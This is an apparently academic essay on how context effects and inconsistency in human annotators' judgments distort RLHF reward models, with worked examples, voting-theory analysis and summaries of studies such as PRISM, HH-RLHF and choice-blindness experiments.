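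Newer models remain sensitive to other options. In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026), a model called Jev picked labels for short texts from a list. Every added option shifted the odds between two existing labels. An option similar to the wrong label took probability mostly from that label, which is a similarity effect rather than an attraction effect. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) tested 12 models with contextual cues instead of decoys and found that frontier models were still highly sensitive to context. Neither larger models nor step-by-step reasoning reliably reduced this sensitivity.

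Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *One Worse Image Flips the Winner*, studied five open-weight models that judge generated images. They showed each judge three good images and a fourth that that judge had rated lower than the top two and rejected in direct comparisons with them. They tried up to fifty different worse images for each set. In 34 to 46% of the sets, the winner depended on which worse image was shown. When they instead used fifty nearly identical copies of one worse image, the winner changed in 9 to 18% of the sets.

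These worse images lost to both leading images, so they were not classic decoys, which favour one of the two. Adding any one of them changed the winner about as often as adding a plain grey square did, so part of the problem is that the judges' choices are unstable whenever the set of images changes. The extra effect of the worse images nearly disappeared when Chang and colleagues showed the judge two images at a time, in both orders, and combined the results.

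How the judge compared images also affected training. The researchers used one of the judges to train an image generator, then used a separate automatic preference score to compare its images with the original generator's. The trained generator won 66.4% of the time when the judge had compared images in pairs, and 55.0% when it had compared them all together. The pairwise method also corrected for the order of the images, so removing the other images from the screen may not explain the whole gain.

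## What does a reward model learn from judgments that depend on context?

A reward model has no information about the batch, the previous item or the other answers on the screen. If one of these changed the annotator's judgment, the change either cancels out in training or affects the scores the model learns to give. Which of these happens depends on whether the context shifts the annotator's ratings of both answers by the same amount, widens the gap between them, or changes which answers get compared.

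### A shift that affects both answers

Suppose an annotator would normally value answer A at 4 and answer B at 3, but has just read an excellent answer to another prompt and now values everything one point lower. In a pairwise comparison this makes no difference, because the shift, c, cancels out:

P(A over B) = sigmoid((r(A) + c) − (r(B) + c)) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

The gap is 1 with or without the shift, so the annotator still chooses A 73% of the time. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, proves more generally that adding any quantity that depends only on the prompt to the reward leaves every Bradley–Terry probability unchanged.

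A reward model trained by regression on ratings learns the shifts that context causes in them. If context lowers both ratings by a point, the model learns scores of 3 and 2 instead of 4 and 3. The order is still correct when both ratings shift equally, but annotators may rate two answers to the same prompt at different times. If A follows an excellent answer and loses a point, while B follows a poor one and gains half a point, A gets a 3 and B gets a 3.5. The model then learns the wrong order. In a pairwise comparison, the annotator judges both answers in the same mood and after the same earlier items, which is a good reason to prefer this format.

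The cancellation fails if the context favours one of the two answers. Suppose the first answer on the screen gets a bonus of 0.5, and the true gap between A and B is 0.8. A then wins 79% of the time when it comes first and 57% when it comes second. If the order is random, A wins 68% of the time overall, close to the 69% it would win without the bonus. So randomizing the order removes most of the error, though it makes the gap look slightly smaller.

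### Where a prompt's offset matters

A reward model trained on ratings may score all answers to some prompts too low, for example because raters happened to see the answers to coding prompts in batches of strong answers. One trained on pairwise comparisons adds an arbitrary constant to the scores of all answers to the same prompt. Neither shift harms the two main uses of a reward model.

Adding the same number to every score for a prompt doesn't change their order, so best-of-n picks the same answer. For reinforcement learning, take a language model that writes A with probability p and B with probability 1 − p:

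expected reward = p × r(A) + (1 − p) × r(B) + c

Raising p changes the expected reward at a rate of r(A) − r(B), because c cancels out. The same happens with any number of answers, because their probabilities sum to one. The expected policy gradient, the average direction in which reinforcement learning adjusts the model, therefore doesn't depend on c. Individual updates do depend on c, because they use only a few sampled answers. If the scores are 101 and 100 instead of 1 and 0, every sampled answer gets a high score and the updates get noisier. Most algorithms deal with this by subtracting an estimate of the prompt's average reward.

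The penalty that keeps the language model near its starting point doesn't bring the offset back either. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give the standard formula for the ideal result of training:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(β × r)

Here β is larger when the penalty is weaker. Adding the same offset c to every answer's reward multiplies every answer's weight by e^(βc), and this factor cancels when the probabilities are scaled to sum to one.

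The offset does matter whenever someone compares scores from different prompts. A chatbot that hides any answer scoring below zero would reject too many answers to some prompts and too few to others. A developer who looks for the model's weaknesses in the lowest-scoring prompts may find only the prompts with the lowest offsets. Keeping the top tenth of all answers as training data has the same problem. The zero point that Ouyang and colleagues set doesn't solve this, because they shifted the scores for all prompts by the same constant.

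Sun and colleagues argue that annotators should compare answers to different prompts. Such answers tend to differ more in quality, so annotators make fewer mistakes. In one of their calculations, a tenfold increase in the variance of quality raises the share of correct labels from 67% to 84%. These comparisons would also help determine the offsets. A shift caused by the annotator's mood would still cancel out, but a shift tied to a single prompt, such as leniency towards answers to a hard question, would not.

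### A stretched scale

If annotators in a narrow batch magnify small differences, the effect doesn't cancel when one response's reward is subtracted from the other's. If A's reward should be 0.5 higher than B's, annotators should choose A 62% of the time, because sigmoid(0.5) = 0.62. If the narrow batch makes the gap feel three times as large, they choose A 82% of the time, because sigmoid(1.5) = 0.82. The reward model therefore learns a gap of 1.5 instead of 0.5.

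A comparison set can spread out annotators' ratings without changing their choices. How often they choose A over B depends on how large the difference seems to them relative to their own inconsistency. If the batch makes them more attentive to small differences, they become more consistent and their choices become more one-sided. If they only spread the same impressions over more of the scale, their ratings and strength labels change but their forced choices don't. Both effects may have been present in Cooper and Yamagishi's narrow listening tests, where more pairs of good systems differed significantly.

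The factor of three is also only an illustration. The largest multiplier that Bakshi and colleagues estimated in their main analysis of Chatbot Arena votes was 1.37, for two versions of one model. That would raise a gap of 0.5 to 0.69 and a preference rate of 62% to 66%. Context may have a larger effect through strength labels. Under the weights that Wang and colleagues used for HelpSteer2-Preference, an annotator who says "much better" instead of "slightly better" triples that pair's influence on training.

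If the stretch is the same for all answers to a prompt, best-of-n still picks the same answer. The stretch has a larger effect on reinforcement learning, because the size of the gap determines how far training moves the language model. The numbers in the table are for a language model that starts out writing A and B equally often.

| | True gap of 0.5 | Stretched gap of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| How often annotators choose A | 62% | 82% |
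| How often the trained model writes A, β = 1 | 62% | 82% |
| How often the trained model writes A, β = 4 | 88% | 99.8% |

Tripling all the gaps has the same effect as tripling β. If every prompt had the same stretch, the developer could undo it by strengthening the penalty. But if only some prompts came from narrow batches, no single penalty would suit them all, and the model would change too much on those prompts or too little on the others. (The shrinking reward in the simulated training by Ramesh and colleagues was also a change of scale, but one that happened while the agent was learning.)

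A reward model trained on both stretched and unstretched judgments of the same pair learns an intermediate reward gap. If half the annotators choose A 62% of the time and the other half choose it 82% of the time, the pooled rate is 72% and the learned gap is 0.94.

Combining different pairs is riskier, because it can change the order of answers, which affects even best-of-n. Suppose three answers to a prompt have true values of 0 for B, 0.5 for A and 0.8 for C. Annotators compare A with B in a narrow batch and C with B in an ordinary one. The reward model learns an inflated gap of 1.5 between A and B and the correct gap of 0.8 between C and B, so it ranks A above C. Direct comparisons of A and C would reduce the error, but each answer in a typical dataset appears in only one comparison, so the reward model has to connect the pairs through features that answers share. If late, narrow batches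 contain answers that differ mainly in formatting, the model may learn to value formatting too highly relative to accuracy. This is a guess, since nobody seems to have tested it.

### Five consistent people and three colours

The order can also change when nobody's judgment depends on what else is on offer. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five people and three colours. Three of them prefer blue to red and red to green. The other two prefer red to green and green to blue.

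If annotators only compare blue with red, blue wins 60% of the time and gets the higher score. If green is added and annotators compare all three pairs equally often, the best Bradley–Terry fit puts red 0.31 above blue and green 1.24 below blue.

| Comparison | Rate in the data | Rate predicted by the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| Red over blue | 40% | 58% |
| Red over green | 100% | 82% |
| Blue over green | 60% | 78% |

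The ranking of red and blue has reversed, although nobody has changed their mind about them. No set of scores fits the data exactly. Red always beats green, so red's score should be far higher than green's. Blue beats red more often than not, so blue's score should be higher still, but then blue shouldn't lose to green 40% of the time. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that training on such data finds the closest fit, weighting each pair by how often annotators compared it. How the reward model ranks red and blue therefore depends on how many comparisons involved green.

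Each colour's average win rate against the other two predicts the order of the scores. Blue wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the other colours, so its average is 60%. Red wins 40% against blue and 100% against green, so its average is 70%. Green's average is 20%. Red has the highest average, so it gets the highest score.

This is the Borda count, a voting rule from the 18th century. Each voter ranks the candidates and gives each one a point for every candidate ranked below it. With five voters, red gets 7 points, blue 6 and green 2. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that Bradley–Terry training ranks answers in Borda order if annotators compare all pairs equally often, the data is unlimited and the model can give each answer any score. Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero (2026), in *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and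 NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules*, credit this equivalence to a 2009 paper by Anderson and colleagues.

At the best fit, each answer's predicted average win rate equals its actual one, since otherwise raising or lowering its score would reduce the loss. A higher score always means a higher predicted average, so the scores rank the answers by their actual average win rates.

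When some answers appear more often than others, the average must weight them accordingly. Halpern and colleagues define the Borda score as the chance that an annotator prefers an answer to one drawn at random from the comparison pool, counting a comparison with itself as a tie. Blue's chance of being preferred is 0.1 higher than red's when the random opponent is blue or red, but 0.4 lower when it is green. Red therefore has the higher Borda score only if green makes up more than a fifth of the pool. A developer could move green's share across that threshold just by changing which models supply the answers.

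### Two meanings of IIA

Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) has two meanings, so Xu and colleagues are right that RLHF assumes it, and Maura-Rivero and colleagues are right that RLHF violates it. Xu and colleagues use the meaning from choice theory, that the odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on which other options are available. Fixed scores always obey this rule. Maura-Rivero and colleagues use the meaning from voting theory, that a group's ranking of A and B depends only on how its members rank those two. Bradley–Terry training violates this condition, because comparisons with green can reverse the ranking of red and blue.

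When people pick a single favourite, blue gets 60% and red gets 40%, whether or not green is on the screen. (The example still violates IIA in the first sense, because adding red to a choice between blue and green changes the odds of blue to green from 60:40 to 60:0.) A developer who tested only whether green changes the choice between blue and red would find no effect, but including green in the comparisons could still change the reward model.

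### Does a majority vote help?

Several annotators often judge the same pair, and developers may keep only the majority's preference. As Halpern and colleagues explain, training then ranks each answer by how many others it beats in a majority vote. Blue comes first because it beats both red and green.

Majority voting works only if the vote reflects the whole population. With three random annotators per pair, a common number, the majority prefers blue to red in 65% of cases, and likewise blue to green. Blue's average win rate is then 65%, still behind red's 68%. With five annotators, blue leads by 68% to 66%. Majority votes also hide how divided people are, because a three-to-two verdict looks the same as a unanimous one.

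Changing the loss is another option. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result by Hollender and Kraiczy that suitably reweighting the Bradley–Terry loss can make the scores consistent with pairwise majorities.

### Hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved their result for hidden context in general, not only for disagreement between people. Hidden context is their term for anything that affects a judgment but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity, the day of the week or the question the annotator was answering. The comparison set also fits this definition. The rate at which one answer beats another in the data is an average over all the situations in which annotators compared them, and training ranks the answers by these averages.

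Sometimes this average is harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if the context adds independent random noise with the same distribution to every answer, the learned order matches the order of the answers' average values (under a mild condition on the noise). The average becomes a problem when the context affects some kinds of answer more than others. For example, side-by-side judging might favour long answers, or a run of terse answers might make a detailed one look better.

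Regression on ratings averages differently, and the difference can matter a great deal. In their example, a chatbot advises students on university admissions, and most of its users come from high-income families. These users slightly prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students, while low-income users benefit greatly from hearing about it. Say that 80% of users lose 1 point when the answer includes the grant and 20% gain 10. The average is a gain of 1.2 points, so regression on accurate ratings would favour including it. In pairwise comparisons, 80% of the choices would favour leaving it out.

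Ratings record how much people care, which a choice leaves out. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that any method that learns only from comparisons, however many it has, will get the order of average values wrong for some population. Their argument for regression on ratings assumes that the ratings are accurate, but range-equalizing bias can distort the strength of feeling they are meant to record.

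They also showed the effect of hidden context on real reward models. In HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic, some annotators chose the more helpful of two answers and others chose the less harmful one. The researchers trained reward models on each half and on the combined data, without indicating which question the annotators had answered. They tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

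| Training data | Prefers the harmful answer to a jailbreak | Agrees with people about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness half | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness half | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both halves | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model ended up between the two, and it preferred the harmful answer to a quarter of the jailbreaks. The hidden variable was the instruction, which probably changes judgments far more than a previous item or a narrow batch would. The experiment shows what happens when a large context effect goes unrecorded, but it doesn't measure the effect of the comparison set.

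### Training on the three colours

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested the colour example on Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model. They generated 2,048 comparisons from the five rankings, fitted a reward model to them and used it to train the language model to name its favourite colour. The trained model almost always answered blue when the data covered only red and blue, but almost always answered red when the data also covered green.

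The result was this extreme because the researchers set the initial penalty for moving away from the original model to zero. Without a penalty, even a small lead in score is enough to make the model answer red nearly every time. With a penalty coefficient of β = 1 and equal starting probabilities for red and blue, a score gap of 0.31 would make red only 58% of the model's red and blue answers.

They compared this with a method based on maximal lotteries, a voting rule that chooses a lottery, meaning a probability for each answer, instead of a single winner. A lottery is maximal if no other lottery would beat it on average in a majority vote. If one answer beats every other answer head to head, the maximal lottery always picks it. The method, called Self-Play Preference Optimization, needs no separate reward model. The language model writes several answers, and each answer's reward is the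 average share of people who prefer it to the others. The trained model almost always answered blue, whether or not the data included green.

The method is robust because its comparison set changes during training. If the model starts by naming each colour a third of the time, red has the highest average win rate, just as in the fixed dataset. But the model also learns to avoid green. Once green makes up less than a fifth of its answers, blue has a higher average win rate than red and can become the model's most common answer.

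Maura-Rivero and colleagues also tested a population with cyclic preferences, in which most people prefer red to blue, most prefer blue to green, and most prefer green to red. Ordinary RLHF converged on one colour, green in their run, although no colour was preferred overall. The maximal-lottery method produced each colour about a third of the time.

These tests are small and use one-word answers and simulated voters, and the maximal-lottery method used preference shares taken directly from the data. In practice, a developer would need a second model to estimate how many people prefer one long answer to another, and that model would be trained on annotators' choices, which also depend on context.

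Maximal lotteries also have drawbacks. Holliday and colleagues found that with Nash learning from human feedback, the family of methods that approximates them, an answer can become less likely after gaining support from annotators if the penalty for moving away from the original model is small enough. They proved that this can't happen with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model directly on pairs using a Bradley–Terry loss. But DPO has the same problem with green, because it also orders answers by Borda count when annotators rank all of them and the original model gives them equal probability.

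It's also not obvious that blue is better. Two of the five people rank it last, while everyone ranks red first or second. Halpern and colleagues note that the Borda count tends to favour answers that most people find acceptable, which some developers may want. The order's dependence on green is harder to defend, since the number of comparisons with green isn't evidence of how people feel about red and blue.

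### Choosing from more than two answers

Xu and colleagues show that the problem can be much worse when annotators pick a favourite from three or more answers. Suppose 60% of people prefer detailed answers, 40% prefer short ones, and nobody cares which of two answers of the same kind they get. If annotators see two detailed answers and one short one, those who prefer detail split their votes, so each detailed answer gets 30% and the short one gets 40%. Training with the extension of Bradley–Terry to several options then gives the short answer a score 0.29 higher (the logarithm of 40/30), although most people prefer detail. If annotators had seen one answer of each kind, the detailed one would have scored 0.41 higher.

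They reproduced this with a real reward model and a single prompt, "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 tended to give short answers and GPT-4 more informative ones. Another copy of GPT-4 simulated the annotators, with instructions to look for a concise answer 30% of the time and an informative one 70% of the time. This simulated annotator picked a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time, regardless of how many answers it was shown.

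The reward model trained on pairs predicted the simulated choices correctly about 70% of the time. The one trained on sets of one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers was right less than half the time, and tended to score the GPT-3.5 answers higher. This is expected because the three GPT-4 answers split 70% of the choices, so each gets about 23%, less than the 30% that go to the GPT-3.5 answer. The experiment used simulated annotators, and answers from the same GPT model were nearly identical, so it shows that this failure can happen but doesn't show that it's common.

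More generally, the kind of answer that most people prefer gets the higher score only if its share of the choices is larger than its share of the answers on screen, counting only screens that show both kinds. If 80% of the language model's answers are detailed, the formula from Xu and colleagues gives these thresholds:

| Answers on the screen | Share of people who must prefer detail for it to score higher |
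|---|---|
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 60% |
| 4 | 66% |
| 9 | 77% |

A pair that shows both kinds has one of each, so the threshold is 50% and a simple majority is enough. This is why Xu and colleagues consider the flaw mild for ordinary pairwise data. In larger sets, it is harder for good answers to score well when the language model already writes mostly good answers, because the votes are split among them.

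Their conclusion about pairs depends on having only two kinds of answer. The colour example also uses pairs, but it has three kinds of answer, and the order still changes. Pairwise data removes the vote-splitting between similar answers, but other comparisons still affect the average win rate.

Xu and colleagues suggest splitting larger choices into pairs, but warn that this may have other flaws. Whether it works depends on what the annotators recorded. If they rank all three answers, those who like detail put both detailed answers above the short one, and the rest do the opposite. Detailed answers then win 60% of their pairings with the short one, which matches the 60% of annotators who prefer detail. But if annotators only pick a favourite, a vote for a detailed answer produces one win over the short answer, while a vote for the short answer produces two wins over detailed ones. Detailed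 answers then win only 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.8), or 43%, of these pairings, so the short answer still wrongly ranks first. InstructGPT's full rankings avoid this problem, but the Community dataset, in which users pick the best of four answers, could have it.

Some other training methods go wrong even with pairwise data. Inclusive learning is meant to produce a language model that reflects the range of people's preferences, so in this example the model should write detailed answers 60% of the time. The method uses the model's probability of writing an exact sequence of words as that answer's score. The result is correct if there are 10 ways to phrase each kind of answer. But if there are 10 ways to phrase the detailed answer and 100 ways to phrase the other, the total probability of a detailed answer falls to 15/115, or 13%. This happens because pairwise data still makes each phrasing of the detailed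 answer only 1.5 times as likely as each phrasing of the other answer.

Xu and colleagues prove that sequence likelihood calibration, a related method, fails in a similar way. They expect both methods to favour long answers, because a long answer can be phrased in more ways. RLHF with a reward model avoids this problem, because the reward adjusts each phrasing's probability under the original model instead of replacing it.

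## Are these effects errors or part of what people prefer?

Suppose an annotator gives an answer a 4 when it appears alone and a 2 when a better answer appears beside it. A reward model has to learn one score for the answer, and neither number is obviously right. The 2 could be a distortion, or it could be the better judgment because the annotator could see from the second answer what the first one left out. The annotator may also be inconsistent and would have changed the rating anyway. Researchers can check for this by having people repeat a judgment with the same comparison set.

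### How much do judgments vary by themselves?

In the repeat test from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten people judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. If we ignore ties, people who pick their usual favourite 80% of the time would repeat their choices this often (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). With only ten participants, the true rate of agreement could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower. The researchers chose pairs with large differences, so people would probably repeat their choices less often on closer pairs.

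If 32% of people change their choice when a researcher adds a third answer, that is no more than this test found without one. But if people are only being inconsistent, about as many should switch from A to B as from B to A. A clear shift in one direction is therefore evidence of a comparison effect, even when individuals are unreliable. This is why the Atari experiment is convincing even though nobody in it rated the same video twice.

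People can be very consistent when they see two identical answers together. In PRISM, Kirk and colleagues found 44 cases in which one person rated the same answer to the same prompt more than once, nearly all because related models gave identical replies on the same screen. The median gap between the scores was 1 point out of 100 and the mean was 5.8. These gaps mostly reflect how precisely people can place a slider, since they could see that the answers were the same. When different people rated an identical prompt and answer, their scores were 35.4 points apart on average.

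The question annotators are asked also matters. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two answers were on a five-point scale, then rated them again later with the answers in reverse order. They gave the same rating in 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity and 19 of 24 for similarity of meaning. The sample is small, but people may find it easier to describe two answers consistently than to say consistently which they prefer.

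### The inconsistent ratings in PRISM

In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many annotations don't reflect a stable preference. They looked for cases in PRISM where one person had rated very similar material more than once, and called a pair of ratings inconsistent if the scores differed by 15 points or more. Of 683 pairs, 136 (20%) were inconsistent.

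Some of these differences in scores may be justified because the answers themselves differed. Of the 136 pairs, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 had identical answers. The paper also reports that the typical PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56.4% of similar pairs, but this figure comes from a much wider pool of about 44,000 pairs. That pool probably contains many different answers to the same prompt, which ought to get different scores.

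The researchers then studied the 44 inconsistent pairs in which the prompt, answer and model were the same. (These are not the 44 cases that Kirk and colleagues found.) The scores in each pair differed by 15 to 90 points, 35 on average.

| Category | Cases | Average gap | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude (no real preference) | 25 | 36.5 | A standard reply to "Hello", rated 10, 50 and 100 |
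| Constructed preference (formed on the spot) | 14 | 33.1 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, rated 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact (confusion or inattention) | 4 | 31.0 | A reply that only repeated the prompt, rated 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | 22.0 | A reply agreeing with a political statement, rated 63 and 85 |

Nobody asked the annotators why their scores differed. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the cases by their own judgment, based on the type of content, the quality of the answer, the pattern of scores, whether the criteria conflicted, and whether anyone could plausibly have a preference. They put all 18 greetings and similar exchanges in the first category. They see the strong link between content and category as support for their classification, but this support is weak because they chose the categories partly by content.

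They also acknowledge that they studied only inconsistent cases. So 57% is the share of non-attitudes among large inconsistencies, not in PRISM as a whole.

The 44 cases also don't show whether the comparison set caused the inconsistency, because the analysis doesn't account for the other answers on the screen. The same polite greeting might get 100 beside a garbled reply and 10 beside a charming one, which would be a contrast effect rather than a lack of preference. But some of the identical answers may have appeared side by side, because after the opening turn PRISM shows two answers from the same model, which can be identical. One repeated prompt was "You can clearly see he is confused and befuddled", which few people would type twice. If both answers were on one screen, a participant may have moved only one of the sliders, which might explain why four of the published examples include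 a score of exactly 50.

Ghafouri and colleagues also analysed PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful it would be to answer a prompt, from 0 to 100. They chose three pairs of prompts that asked for essentially the same thing in different words. For a pair about security research, 22% of people gave the two prompts scores more than 30 points apart, but the averages differed by only 1.1 points. People changed their ratings in both directions, which looks like ordinary inconsistency. For a pair about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, 24% gave scores more than 30 points apart and the averages differed by 14.9 points, so the wording probably did change people's judgments.

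### Do people know what they chose?

If people really prefer one answer to another, we might expect them to notice when someone tells them they chose the other one. Wu (2026) tested this in *Aligning to Illusions* with 50 online workers, who each judged 20 pairs of AI answers from the HH-RLHF dataset. After some choices, workers saw a new page with one answer under the words "You selected this response as the better one" and a request to justify the choice. Four times per worker, the page showed the answer they had rejected.

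Participants pointed out only 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%, and 39 of the 50 people never objected. Psychologists call this failure choice blindness. In an earlier experiment with photographs of faces, people noticed 13% of swaps.

Wu then used language models to work out which answer each justification described, and checked their classifications by hand.

| What the justification described | Share of swaps |
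|---|---|
| Nothing specific to either answer | 35.5% |
| The answer the person had originally chosen | 34.5% |
| The swapped answer | 21.0% |
| The swap itself | 9.0% |

The most striking result is that 21% defended the swapped answer. One of them had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the other answer as "specific and accurate" even though it contained errors. But a larger group looked at the swapped answer and gave reasons that fitted their original choice. They must have remembered something about the answer they preferred, although they didn't report the swap.

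The experiment shows that people often fail to notice a false report of their choice, but they may still have had a preference when they chose. The justification page displayed only one answer, so participants had to remember an unfamiliar text to notice the swap. Some may have noticed and assumed that the website had made a mistake. Wu didn't ask anyone to choose again, which would have tested more directly whether their preferences were stable. However, participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, so many of the pairs were probably close.

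The 91% of swaps that went unnoticed is also not an estimate of how many training labels are wrong. Each swap happened after the choice, and an ordinary annotation platform would have recorded the original choice correctly.

Wu separately tested the effect of wrong labels by flipping some at random before training reward models. Flipping about 16% of the labels for a small model, or 33% for a larger one, halved the average score gap between preferred and rejected answers. For the small model, flipping 30% lowered accuracy on test pairs by only 4.5 percentage points. Random label errors therefore mainly make a reward model less confident. A comparison effect that consistently favours one kind of answer could do more harm, because more data wouldn't cancel it out.

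### Distortion, partial information or learning?

Once a researcher has ruled out plain unreliability, there is still a dispute about what the remaining shift means.

On one view, these effects are measurement artefacts that developers should remove. This is convincing when the context has nothing to do with the answer. A medical answer doesn't get worse because the annotator has just read an excellent poem, and the patient who later reads the answer won't have seen the poem. The same goes for an answer's position on the screen.

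It is hard to decide which judgment is free of distortion. Rating each answer alone can introduce its own distortion. In Hsee's experiment, people who saw only one dictionary gave too little weight to its number of entries because they had nothing to compare it with. Removing inconsistent annotators can also shift the ratings. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on average, so removing them would make the reward model stricter. Ghafouri and colleagues measured consistency here by how much a person's ratings varied within a theme, such as self-harm, so someone who carefully distinguished mild prompts from severe ones could look inconsistent.

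Another view is that people often construct their preferences when asked, but those preferences still carry information. The neutral reply about Kanye West could reasonably seem balanced on one day and evasive on another. Both scores reflect something the annotator cares about, and the context only changed which concern stood out. If someone chooses A over B in 75% of contexts, a developer can treat that as a weak preference for A.

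Ghafouri and colleagues agree that this is often the right interpretation. They object that the same 75% could come from someone with no preference, or from someone who reacts to wording or order. The percentage also depends on which contexts the developer samples. Suppose an annotator chooses A 90% of the time when accuracy stands out and 40% of the time when brevity does. If accuracy stands out in 70% of the contexts and brevity in the rest, A wins 75% of the time. If accuracy stands out in 30%, A wins 55% of the time.

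On a more positive view, alternatives teach the annotator what a good answer could contain. Suppose one answer about a medicine lists its side effects, and a second adds that the medicine is dangerous with alcohol. An annotator who then lowers the first answer's rating has learned that the first answer left out something important. The lower rating is better informed, so correcting it would be a mistake.

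*Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) found something like this when nine software developers graded a language model's attempts to extract the names of people, companies and other things from tweets. Five of the nine wanted to add new criteria after seeing unexpected kinds of failure, and several wanted to go back and change earlier grades. One said of a rule about hashtags, "I think it's hard to know until you see it". The researchers call this criteria drift.

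But the drift wasn't always an improvement. Two participants started with the rule that every extracted name must be a proper noun, then relaxed it to "most" after seeing that the model often broke it. They may have realized that the rule was too strict, or just got used to the model's mistakes. One participant twice gave an output a bad grade just to stay consistent with earlier grades. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) also found that people changed their criteria after seeing outputs, and it asks how much of the drift is genuine and how much is a reaction to those particular outputs.

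An annotator's reason can help to tell learning from contrast. "It doesn't mention alcohol" still makes sense when the other answer is gone, while "It looked weak next to the other one" depends on the comparison. HelpSteer3 requires annotators to justify each rating without mentioning the other answer, which encourages the first kind of reason, although they could still invent one afterwards, as some of Wu's participants did.

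### What is the annotator's judgment for?

Whether a lower rating is an error also depends on why the developer asked for ratings. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators. They can extend the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time to assess. They can provide evidence about facts or about what a community believes or prefers. Or they can exercise authority, so that their decision counts because of who they are, not because it is correct.

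Coyne's distinctions lead to different advice about a rating that fell because a better answer appeared beside it, although his paper is not about comparison effects.

| Role of the judgment | When the lower rating should stand | What to do otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Extends the designers' judgment | The designers would also lower it | Overrule the annotator and clarify the guidelines |
| Evidence about facts | The better answer exposed a real error or omission | Check the facts and restore the rating |
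| Evidence about a community's views | The community would also judge the answer against such alternatives | Collect ratings in a more realistic setting |
| Exercise of authority | The annotators stand by it after a fair process | Ask them to reconsider |

InstructGPT is Coyne's main example of extension. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they were training the model to follow their own preferences as researchers, and they screened annotators partly by how often they agreed with the researchers. Under extension, designers can settle whether these effects are errors by deciding what a 4 means. If it means "correct and complete", seeing a better answer alongside shouldn't change the rating. If it means "as good as the best current models", the same answer's rating should fall as models improve. But the designers' own example ratings are also made against some comparison set, so they need to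 check that their standard doesn't shift in the same way.

When annotators provide evidence about facts, seeing a better answer beside the one they are rating is useful if it helps them find a mistake. If the answer contains no error, its correctness rating shouldn't fall, however impressive the other answer is. When annotators provide evidence about a community's views, it is less clear whether they should see an alternative. Most chatbot users see a single answer, so a rating given alone may better predict their reaction, but a rating given beside an alternative may better reflect what they would want if they knew what was possible.

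Correcting the rating is hardest for a developer to justify when annotators have authority. Coyne compares annotators in this role to a small legislature, chosen at random or to represent the population, whose decisions the developer has agreed to respect. A developer who restored the original rating because the lower one seemed unreasonable would be overruling them. But the developer also decides which answers appear together, and could use that choice to raise or lower the ratings. A fair process would need a rule, set in advance, for choosing the alternatives. Most paid annotators don't have this authority, because nobody selected them to represent the public.

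Coyne recommends using different models for different qualities, such as extension for style, evidence for factual accuracy, and authority for politically controversial questions. A single drop in an overall rating could therefore be partly an error and partly legitimate. He also points out that instructions often don't tell annotators whose standard to apply. An annotator asked only whether an answer is "helpful" cannot know whether a better alternative should affect the rating.

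### Would the annotator stand by the change?

A researcher could ask the annotators themselves. The annotators would first rate a set of answers one at a time. Some days later, they would rate half of the answers alone again and the other half beside a better answer. Whenever a rating changed, the researcher would show the annotator both ratings, explain what had been on the screen each time, and ask which rating to keep and why.

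The answers rated alone twice provide the baseline. Suppose annotators keep the lower of their two ratings 50% of the time for these answers, but 80% of the time when the lower rating came from seeing a better answer. They would then be endorsing the effect of the comparison. If they kept that lower rating only 20% of the time, they would be treating the effect as a mistake.

Choice blindness is a problem for this test, because people may defend whatever rating they believe they gave. The researcher could show some annotators the two ratings without revealing which came from which session, and see whether they still prefer the same one. The researcher could also have annotators rate new answers one at a time. Someone who has learned that an answer about a medicine should mention alcohol will mark down the next one that doesn't, even with no better answer beside it. A simple contrast effect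 shouldn't carry over to new answers only when they have the same omission.

No published study seems to have run this test on feedback for language models. *Who Validates the Validators?* comes closest. Some of its participants wanted to change their earlier grades, but they were revising their criteria, and nobody told them how the comparison set had affected them.

How much the annotator's answer would matter depends on which of Coyne's models applies. It matters most when annotators have authority. When they provide evidence about facts, they can sincerely stand by a wrong rating, and when they extend the designers' judgment, the designers make the final decision. The test also has its own comparison set, because an annotator deciding which rating to keep has both answers in mind. This may favour the rating they gave when they saw both.

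## Can a reward model learn the context and then set it aside?

Suppose a developer has decided that the batch distorted some ratings, but new ratings would be expensive. The developer can try to estimate the distortion and remove it. The general recipe treats each judgment as a sum:

rating = quality of the answer + effect of the context + noise

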